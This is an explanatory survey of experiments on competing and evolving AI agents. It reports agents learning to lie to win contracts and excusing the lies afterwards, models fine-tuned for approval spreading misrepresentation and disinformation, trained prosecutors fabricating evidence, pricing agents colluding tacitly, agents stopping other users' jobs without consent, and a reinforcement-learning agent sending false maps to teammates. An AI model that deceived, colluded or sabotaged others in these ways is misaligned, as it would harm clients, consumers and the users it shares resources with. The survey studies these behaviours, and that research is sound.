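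The format of the contests may explain part of the rise in wins. The "before" figures match those from contests in which each bidder made a single written proposal. Neither side won more than 12% of those, so the client must usually have hired nobody. In the contests that ran over several turns, one of the two bidders always won, so the average win rate was 50%. An agent rewrote its instructions after a five-turn session. If the later contests also ran over several turns, wins would have become more common even with the old instructions.

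Ying and colleagues also report that the share of turns containing a lie rose from 48% to 63% on average. This measure is hard to interpret because it should equal the share of sessions with a lie when a contest has only one turn, but it was far lower in the single-proposal contests. The count of false claims is a safer measure to rely on.

The researchers had three models rewrite their instructions after one scenario, then tested whether the new instructions worked in nine others. Some agents received guidance for the rewriting. One version described truthfulness as a disadvantage and encouraged deceptive tactics. Another told agents not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Agents that had not rewritten their instructions won 11% to 22% of the new contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with the deceptive guidance, and Qwen won 67% with the honest guidance.

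Ying and colleagues infer from this that deception transfers to new tasks better than honesty does. But agents given the honest guidance still lied. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session under it, against fewer than four with no guidance, though they made them in fewer turns. The comparison is therefore between two groups that both made false claims, one of which had been instructed not to lie. Whether an agent that told the truth could win these contracts remains unknown.

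The researchers also asked the agents which of their own statements had been deceptive. Agents given honest guidance or none identified all their false statements. With deceptive guidance, Gemini identified only 67% of its false statements and Qwen 70%. When agents admitted to lying, they usually defended it. Gemini called a false figure for its budget a necessary move to protect its profit, and in other answers, agents described lies as bluffing or negotiating skill. Qwen said it was following its instructions, which would be quite accurate for an agent under deceptive guidance, since its prompt put winning ahead of ethics. The agents gave these reasons when asked afterwards, so the reasons may not be what caused the lies.

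Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, biologists' term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once the whole population follows it. Their experiment does not test for that, because it has no population in which a few honest bidders could try to spread among liars, and each agent revises its instructions only once. Most real contractors also have to deliver the work eventually, but in this market the client hires once, never sees the finished work and cannot warn anyone else, so bidders face no penalty for lying.

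### Training on an audience's approval

A developer can also change a model's weights, rather than its prompts, to suit an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on both and chose one. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

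They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on material not used in training. A score of 50% would mean that training had made no difference. They also used GPT-4o to check the texts for harmful content, counting populist rhetoric as harmful. The table shows the results for text feedback, with each gain next to the harmful content from the same training run.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% | Harmful content before and after |
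|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
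| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

The models' false or unsupported claims were often small. After training, one model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

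The most widely quoted figures from *Moloch's Bargain* are more dramatic, partly because they are relative. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Some of the quoted pairs also combine figures from different training runs. In sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run that gained 6.3 points had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the 14.0% rise came from a run that gained 5.9 points.

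Harm and success did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became hardly any more persuasive, yet the share containing a misrepresentation rose from about nine in a thousand to thirteen. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. The harm also depended a good deal on who was judging. When El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, the trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

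The gains in persuasion held up better with real people. In 925 comparisons, human participants chose the trained Llama's product description 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate predicted using simulated customers.

Reinforcement learning can push a model much further in the same direction. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell what a model had made up. The reward was the change in a simulated juror's estimated probability of convicting. When the juror started at 10%, the smaller model raised that probability to an average of 59% before training and 96% after a hundred training steps. The models invented about one claim per trial before training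 and more than six afterwards.

Logical argument was associated with a larger change in the juror's mind, as were fabrication and pressure, and the reward did not depend on which tactic a model used. Many of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their fabricated claims were true, models with more training were more likely to accept the same claims as facts. Teaching a model to recognise fabrications made it nearly perfect at recognising them, but it still misled the juror about as often as before.

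Penalising misleading tactics in the reward cut their number by more than half, but persuasion then improved by only about 27% in the smaller model, compared with about 75% without the penalty. A firm that used the penalty when its rivals didn't would have the less persuasive model, and its customers might never learn that the penalty was the reason.

### Two sellers with one prompt

Two sellers can harm their customers without lying, through tacit collusion, which means keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied simulated markets with two sellers, both running on GPT-5.2. Economists compare prices in such markets with the competitive price, at which the sellers are in equilibrium, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge.

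Tian's sellers set prices for thirty periods in each of four markets. Each seller saw its own costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's prices, and they could not exchange messages. Their prompts shared a block for strategic advice, which was empty at first. After each round of markets, another model read both sellers' records and rewrote the advice. Tian told it to stick to general principles and not quote particular prices, and forbade it to turn the advice into a secret channel.

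The sellers charged more than the competitive price even without advice. Three rewrites of the prompt did not significantly change their total profit, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would have earned under monopoly pricing (p = 0.03, the only significant difference among several comparisons). The sellers behaved similarly in four new markets. Optimising the prompt therefore seems to have stabilised existing collusion.

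The evolved advice reads much like a guide for an ordinary shopkeeper. A seller following it watches the gap between its own price and its rival's, raises its price when the rival's drifts up, avoids matching the rival exactly, and stops testing higher prices after a couple of poor results. The advice includes nothing about cooperation, but when both sellers follow it, they tend to raise their prices together and not undercut each other.

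The set-up made that outcome easier to reach, because the model that wrote the advice did so to raise the sellers' combined profit and had access to both sellers' accounts. In most real markets, each firm would tune its own prompt on its own results and might well find that undercutting its rivals is profitable.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that collusion weakens when sellers differ. Its pricing agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two identical agents instructed to care about long-run profit settled about 22% above the competitive price. When one of the two cared only about immediate profit, the figure fell to 10%, and when one had less data about past prices, it fell to 7%. With identical agents, adding a third seller raised the figure to 36%, but it dropped to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five.

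A difference in model size hardly mattered. A larger and a smaller version still reached 21%, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Buying from different suppliers may therefore not be enough to keep prices competitive if all the firms give their agents the same goals and data.

Selection could remove those differences. In the token market, the program copied the most profitable survivors. If many firms likewise copied whichever pricing agent had earned the most, their agents might soon share a recent ancestor and much of its prompt. They would then resemble Keppo and colleagues' identical pairs, which kept prices well above the competitive level, although no firm had set out to collude.

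### What is passed on, and who selects

These experiments differ in what one version passes to the next and in who or what decides which version continues.

| Study | What is passed on | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A prompt, rewritten blindly | Profit and bankruptcy |
| Qi and colleagues | A prompt, rewritten in light of results | Income from auctions and bankruptcy |
| Hintze | A program that trains the next model | The cost and accuracy of copying |
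| Ying and colleagues | One agent's own instructions | The agent, after a win or a loss |
| El and Zou | One model's weights | A simulated audience's votes |
| Wei and colleagues | One model's weights | A simulated juror's change of mind |
| Tian | One prompt for two sellers | A model that reads both sellers' records |

Pilgrim, Qi and Hintze and their colleagues show selection in a population, in which some agents leave descendants, others do not, and the mix of agents changes. The other four studies show individual adaptation, because a single model or prompt changes and no agent replaces another. El and Zou's method comes closest to population selection, since it keeps one of two texts and discards the other, but it selects texts, not agents, and the model then learns from the winning texts.

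The distinction affects what could go wrong and how people might prevent it. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, an agent that never learned whether it had won would have nothing to reflect on and would stop adapting. Keeping agents ignorant made no difference in the token market, because the selection happened outside them. The people who run that market would have to change what it charges for or which agents they copy.

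Individual adaptation can also produce the variation that selection acts on. About nine in ten sessions contained a lie before any rewriting, so if firms copied the bidders that won the most contracts, there would be few honest agents for liars to replace. Selection would act mainly on differences among the liars, such as how convincing they are or how rarely clients catch them. It could have a larger effect in a population that started out honest, but nobody has run that experiment.

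Another weakness is that the judges were simulated, with GPT-4o or a smaller related model playing the client, the auditor, the customers and the voters. A trained model may learn to suit that particular judge, and El and Zou tested only one model's sales pitches on human participants. Those participants chose between descriptions and did not have to use the product. Real customers can return goods, leave reviews, sue, or stop dealing with a seller who misled them.

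How closely a real market would resemble the token market depends on its prices. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which agents pay for both errors and tokens, as most businesses do in some form. Their published averages allow a rough guess at the result. The average agent from the end of the accuracy market would lose 373 units a round, and the average agent from the end of the token market would lose 510. The agents from the accuracy market would last longer, even though they write almost three times as much. If each token cost more than about 1.5 units instead of 1, the agents from the token market would last longer.

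## Whether cooperation survives selection among language-model agents

When agents met only once over a shared database, copying the high scorers spread the practice of flooding the database and left everyone worse off. The same happens in any social dilemma where selfish agents benefit from cooperators as much as cooperators benefit from each other. Cooperation survives selection only if something gives cooperators a larger share of the benefits than selfish agents get.

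### How cooperators can come out ahead

Under direct reciprocity, the same agents meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose each pair meets over the database ten times, and some agents play tit for tat: they hold back at the first meeting and then copy the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 each. An agent that always floods earns 14 from a tit-for-tat partner (5 at the first meeting and 1 at each of the other nine), while the partner earns 9. Two flooding agents earn 10 each. If pairs form at random, tit for tat spreads whenever it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population, or about 6%.

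Reputation can reward an agent that never meets the same partner twice, because other agents learn what it did and treat it accordingly. Suppose helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b, and donors help only recipients with a good record. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which this rule keeps out free riders:

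qb > c

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. If help costs 1 and is worth 2, donors have to know the record more than half the time. At q = 0.4, an agent that never helps saves 1 each time and loses only 0.8 in help from others, so free riding spreads.

Even when the condition holds, agents that help everyone can undermine the rule. When there are no free riders, they earn as much as agents that check records, so they can become common by chance. Free riders can then return. More stable rules let an agent refuse to help another with a bad record without damaging its own record.

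Cooperators also do better if they mostly meet each other, a pattern biologists call assortment. In animals the usual reason is kinship, since relatives live close together and share traits. A rough equivalent among AI agents would be copies of one prompt working for the same firm. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, fifty GPT-4o agents arranged in a network played a repeated prisoner's dilemma while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

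Group selection favors cooperation when groups of cooperators leave more copies than groups of selfish agents, even though selfish agents do better within each group. In the mathematical models of *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), cooperation increased when groups varied more and decreased when selection within groups was stronger. There is some evidence that group selection also sustains cooperation among language-model agents. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts became selfish under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection.

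Agents can pay to punish selfish ones, which makes selfishness less profitable. But an agent that cooperates and leaves the punishing to others avoids the expense. One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, some strategies did this, and agents imitated higher earners. When punishment costs were higher, the whole population adopted the same cooperative strategy.

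### Ten generations of the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop reputation-based cooperation on their own. Each population had twelve agents running on the same model, and each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In each of twelve rounds, the program paired the agents, and one agent in each pair chose how much to give up. The other received twice that amount.

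No two agents met more than once, which ruled out direct reciprocity. But a donor could see what share of its resources the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. The average agent would finish with 30,720 units if every agent always gave everything, and would still have 10 if none gave anything.

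The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then adapted those strategies to write their own. Vallinder and Hughes continued this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

On average, cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably among those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash. It declined in all five GPT-4o runs, though it started so low that the absolute drop was tiny. One of Claude's first-generation strategies began by giving 40%, while one from the tenth generation began with 62% and gave much less to recipients who had been stingy. In a similar pair of examples from GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

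The runs behind these averages differed widely. Cooperation took off in only three of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those three, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population has to start above some threshold of generosity. That's plausible, but even if starting generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would have the three highest starting values one time in ten.

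The reputation condition cannot explain why the models differed. Recipients gained twice what donors gave up, and after the first round donors always knew something about the recipient's record, so qb was well above c for all three models. The condition applies to populations that already use reputation to decide whom to help, and doesn't show how a population starts doing so.

When donors could see only the recipient's last gift and nothing earlier in the chain, cooperation grew less among Claude's agents and did not emerge at all among Gemini's. When agents could punish a recipient by spending some units to remove twice as many, Claude's agents became richer on average, although they punished in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

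### Selection or biased rewriting

Cooperation might also have grown because Claude tends to write more generous strategies when asked to modify old ones. In the Price equation, the rise would then come from the mutation term, and the selection term might contribute little. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. In the runs they examined most closely, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

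There are also signs of selection. The survivors had been more generous than the dropped agents in six generations of the best Claude run and in two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Both processes probably contributed, but these data don't show how much each did.

Pilgrim and colleagues repeated the objection and designed their neutral runs partly to address it. Keeping a random half of the agents each generation would provide the same control in the donor game.

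### Repeated games between two agents

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) focused on direct reciprocity, which the donor game excluded, and applied the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) to four newer models from three companies. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into programs. The programs played each other for 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the database example.

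Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated selection in populations of twelve with a Moran process, which replaces one agent at a time. At each step, the simulation copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and removes another at random. An agent that earns 3 is twice as likely to be copied as one that earns 1.5. Chance matters in a population this small, but eventually all twelve agents have the same attitude. If every attitude earned the same, each would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

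The table shows how often aggressive agents took over in 500 runs for some of the models and prompts. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

| | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal payoffs** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain prompt** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
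| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-refined** | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain prompt** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, real-world scenario** | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini, plain prompt** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without errors, aggressive agents took over less often than chance would predict from their starting share, for every model and prompt in the study, even when they began as the majority. Their lower payoffs explain this result. With the plain prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies earned almost 3 points a round from each other, while its aggressive strategies earned 1.9 against cooperative ones and 1 against each other. Aggressive strategies could have earned 5 against a partner that never retaliated.

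Errors weaken this protection because retaliation depends on reading the other agent's moves correctly. If two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and this can continue until another accident ends it. With errors and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with which company made the model, but the prompts seem to matter about as much. When Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive strategies went from earning 61% as much as its cooperative ones to earning 91% as much. When the aggressive strategies started as the majority, they took over in 59% of runs, up from 12%. With the plain prompt, that rate ranged only from 12% to 36% across the four models. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that some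 of the differences between companies may reflect coding ability, because each company's own model also turned its strategies into programs.

Whether cooperation survives also depends on the game, even when the model stays the same. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents running on Kimi-K2 write programs that could read the opponent's program before choosing a move. After each match, the agents could rewrite their programs in response to what they had seen. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured what each type earned against each other type and used the replicator equation to work out which would spread.

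In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour. There, agents that simply maximised their own payoff displaced the cooperative and deceptive agents from any starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit for tat is easy to write as a program in the prisoner's dilemma, while cooperating on a grid requires harder reasoning about space and time.

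Agents instructed to deceive did not earn substantially more than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, they soon found that variants of tit for tat were hard to exploit, so a population of agents told to deceive may still cooperate much of the time.

### Large groups and large populations

Retaliation is much harder to target in a group, because an agent that stops contributing to a shared fund hurts the cooperators along with the free rider. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies selection in three group games, using strategies that six models wrote in advance.

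In one of the games, each agent can contribute 1 to a public fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among the group. A contributor gets back 0.5 of its contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In another game, agents harvest a shared resource that grows back slowly, and they deplete it if everyone takes too much in even one round.

The simulation had 512 users, each with one of the six models and either an exploitative or a collective instruction. After each generation, the 64 highest earners kept their agents. The others copied another user's model and instruction, choosing high earners more often, and a tenth of these choices then mutated. Willis and colleagues ran this 100 times for each game, with groups of four and groups of 64.

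Exploitative agents won every run of every game except the shared-resource game with groups of four. In that case, agents given a collective instruction won all 100 runs, and the final population achieved 73% of the possible gain in welfare. With groups of 64, the final population achieved 5%.

Willis and colleagues attribute the exception partly to group selection. When half the users want collective behaviour, one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of collective agents, and these groups earn far more than the rest. A random group of 64 would practically never be all collective.

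Willis and colleagues also report that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when users ask for selfish strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this seems to conflict with the cooperative results from the Moran process. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the newer models' outcomes were worse partly because the older models didn't follow the instruction as well. Mistral 7b wrote almost the same strategies whether the prompt asked for exploitation or for the collective good. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote consistently selfish strategies on request, but when asked for the collective good, it was the only model whose strategies got the most out of the shared resource at every group size. A more capable model can therefore make a group better or worse off, depending on what its users ask for and what selection rewards.

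A large population is different from a large group, and it can help cooperation. Huynh and colleagues studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone may lose what they kept. The researchers ran the game with five models in various combinations and calculated which models would spread if agents imitated higher earners.

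In a population of six, all the agents play in the same group and face the same risk, so the agent that contributes least earns most. Selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups met the target 47% of the time under this selection, whereas choosing the model at random would have given 76%.

With a population of thirty, agents played in different groups and compared earnings across them, so a model that caused its own group to fail now looked worse than a model in a successful group. At risks of 50% and 90%, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its share. The switch to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight. At a risk of 10%, selection favoured Qwen3 in both the smaller population and the population of thirty.

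Gemini's contributions may have been more a habit than a strategy. It contributed about the same amount at every level of risk, including zero, when contributing could not help anyone. Three of the other four models also contributed when there was no risk. Selection can spread such a habit where it is profitable, but agents with the habit may not adjust when conditions change.

### The same model under different conditions

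Whether cooperation survived among GPT-4o agents depended heavily on the setting. In the donor game, where an agent never had a second chance to reward or punish the same partner, the agents became less generous in every run. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, aggressive agents with the plain prompt started as a third of the population and took over in only 14% of runs of the Moran process. In the network experiment, cooperation lasted for 100 generations.

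Comparisons between studies are weak evidence because the prompts, payoffs and selection rules all differ. Better evidence comes from studies that change the conditions but keep the same models. Shorter records reduced cooperation in the donor game, and errors and more refined aggressive strategies reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. When agents shared a resource, groups of 64 did much worse than groups of four. Comparing earnings across groups instead of within one changed which model won the collective-risk game. The choice of model also matters, as the donor game showed, but a ranking of models from one game is a poor guide to their ranking in another.

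The studies also differ in what agents inherit. In the donor game, new agents inherited advice and could revise it, for better or worse. In the Moran process, an agent inherited only an attitude and drew its strategies from a fixed set. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation likewise kept the three types and their average payoffs fixed. Biased rewriting between generations therefore cannot explain the last two results, but the selection step in those studies also could not have produced a new way to cooperate or to exploit cooperators.

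### Separate agents on a shared budget

Agents can leave a group worse off even when nobody copies or removes them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served every user. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. In others, users' agents shared a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, or a group order or booking.

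Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the shared budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. When the agents could not communicate, they achieved 7%.

Selfishness explains only part of how these agents behave. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted on the shared budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, but the group usually did better in runs where this happened.

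At the clinic, many agents were too deferential. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment, but Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. In group orders, the agent placing the order often did so before reading the others' messages.

The agents did much better when the rules changed, even though the models stayed the same. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, to finish the booking before ending the call, and to act on information from other callers. Opus 5 then got the urgent patient an appointment in time and the displaced patient a new one in 95.3% of cases, up from 70.5% and above the coordinator's 84.3%. For group orders, they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran Opus 5's failed orders with this block, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without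 it.

These fixes require someone who can set rules for every agent. A clinic can do that on its own booking system, but agents that meet on the open internet may have no common operator.

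## What reinforcement learning among competing agents produces

In most of the experiments on cooperation, the models' weights stayed fixed while prompts, strategies or the mix of agents changed. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the weights change too, so behaviour that earned the most reward earlier in training may earn little once the other agents have adapted.

### How one agent's progress becomes another's task

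Suppose two agents play against each other, and one finds a tactic that wins more often. The rules and rewards haven't changed, but the other agent's usual play now loses, so its learning algorithm starts to favour anything that works against the new tactic. Once it finds a reply, the first agent's tactic stops working and that agent has to learn again. Each advance gives the opponent a new and usually harder problem that nobody designed. Researchers call this sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

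The best-known example is a game of hide-and-seek that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues ran at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated area with walls, boxes and two ramps. They could push the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. The reward did not depend on what anyone did with the boxes or ramps.

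| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
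| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride a box only because the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on the box they were gripping. The agents found other flaws in the simulator, and some hiders ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes.

Scores are a poor measure of progress in such a game, because an agent's score can drop even as its skill improves if its opponents improve faster. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two ran out of time to lock them all.

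Hammond and colleagues worry that the same process could run unchecked among deployed agents and give them capabilities for purposes nobody understands. Hide-and-seek shows that the process can go further than its designers expect, but it stopped earlier under some training conditions. Fewer stages appeared when the room layouts varied less, and the agents never reached the fourth stage when each update used a small batch of experience. Baker and colleagues doubt that a seventh stage exists in this environment.

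### Self-play, populations and evolution

Baker and colleagues used self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. This helps the agent learn because its opponent is always about as good as it is. But the agent may learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat earlier ones. Developers can counter this by including stored older versions among the opponents, or by training several different agents side by side.

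In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained thirty agents together at DeepMind to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, on maps that changed every game. The agents saw only the screen and the points. A matchmaking program chose teammates and opponents of similar skill, so that the result of each game was uncertain enough to learn from.

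An evolutionary loop ran on top of this learning. Each agent had its own internal reward, a formula that turned events such as picking up a flag into a score. While each agent learned to raise its score, the program tracked how often it won and replaced weak agents with mutated copies of strong ones. The mutations changed the internal reward and settings such as the speed of learning. Selection worked on the same agents as learning but at a different speed, and it kept the internal rewards that led to wins. This method is called population-based training.

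On maps that were new to everyone, two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two experienced human players. A pair of professional game testers practised for twelve hours against two agents that had stopped learning, and still won only a quarter of the games. The agents reacted faster and aimed better than people, but they kept their lead when the researchers reduced their aim to human accuracy. A simpler agent trained by self-play levelled off below strong human players, but it also lacked several of the new components, so the difference cannot be attributed to population training alone.

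### Aggression and false messages

In the shared-database example, holding back was a single move. Real agents have to learn how to cooperate or compete through many small steps, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the definition of a social dilemma to cover this. Let R be the payoff when both agents cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. A dilemma requires

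R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The last two inequalities are called greed and fear. Greed means an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear means it loses by being the only one to cooperate. In the database game, R is 3, P is 1, T is 5 and S is 0, so all the conditions hold. In a sequential social dilemma, the payoffs are totals over a whole game. The researchers classify an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) as cooperative or defecting by a measure such as how often it attacks.

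In the Gathering game, two agents collected apples worth 1 each, which grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while but earned no reward. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were very plentiful, aggression stayed low because one agent could not collect them all and so gained nothing by removing the other.

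A second game, Wolfpack, rewarded two wolves more for catching prey together than alone. Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, even though both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so in both games the larger networks learned more of the difficult behaviour. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games.

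Competition for a limited resource can also teach an agent to mislead. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team of agents that shared information through numerical messages. In one task, six agents had to visit every free cell of a grid, and only the first visit to a cell earned a reward. The researchers then replaced one agent with another that learned to maximise its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning.

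The newcomer scored 103.7 when it could send messages and 45.5 when it could not, a gain of 128%. In two other tasks, sending messages raised its score by 229% and 112%. A decoder that could read the team's honest messages recovered false maps from the newcomer's messages. Nobody had rewarded the newcomer for harming the team. When it did not compete with the others for cells, sending messages made no difference to its performance.

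When the rest of the team resumed learning, they recovered nearly all their losses, and the newcomer's score fell to 32.9, below its score without sending messages. Misleading the others helped the newcomer only while they could not adapt. The newcomer was not trained again in response, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to later work, so their experiment covers two steps of what might be a long autocurriculum.

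### Doing well and doing better than a rival

The agents in Gathering had an absolute reward, based only on the apples they collected themselves. Removing a rival was worth the effort because it left them more apples. A relative reward, which depends on how far an agent is ahead of its rivals, can make harming them worthwhile even when doing so frees up no resources.

Suppose two agents each finish 10 jobs an hour. Either can jam the other's queue, which lowers its own output by 1 job an hour and the other agent's by 4. The table gives one agent's jobs per hour, with its lead over the other in brackets.

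| | The other works normally | The other jams |
|---|---|---|
| **Work normally** | 10 (0) | 6 (−3) |
| **Jam** | 9 (+3) | 5 (0) |

An agent paid by the job does better not to jam whatever the other does, since it finishes 10 jobs rather than 9 if the other works normally and 6 rather than 5 if the other jams. If it is paid for its lead over the other agent, it should always jam. When both are paid for their lead, both jam, and each finishes 5 jobs instead of 10 with neither ahead.

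Many reward schemes fall in between. If an agent's reward is its own jobs minus λ times its rival's, jamming raises its reward when 4λ is more than 1, so even a weight of 0.3 on the rival's results is enough.

Selection is relative too, because in the replicator equation a type grows only if its fitness is above average. If fitness is the number of jobs finished and there are N agents, jamming one rival lowers an agent's own fitness by 1 and the population's total by 5, so the average falls by 5/N. The agent gains relative to the average only if N is less than 5. In a larger population, most of the benefit of hurting one rival goes to the other agents.

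According to Hammond and colleagues, it is still largely an open question whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict. Some evidence comes from models that were only prompted to compete, not trained to. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) put language-model agents in a losing position, gave them a relative objective, and let them use an ordinary tool that could turn a rival's lead into their own. In one setting, 43 of the 44 cases of interference came from agents that the rival was blocking at that moment. Whether agents interfered depended on how the environment presented the tool, and competition gave them a reason to use it. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that competitive pressure made the results of debates between language models less accurate and less reliable.

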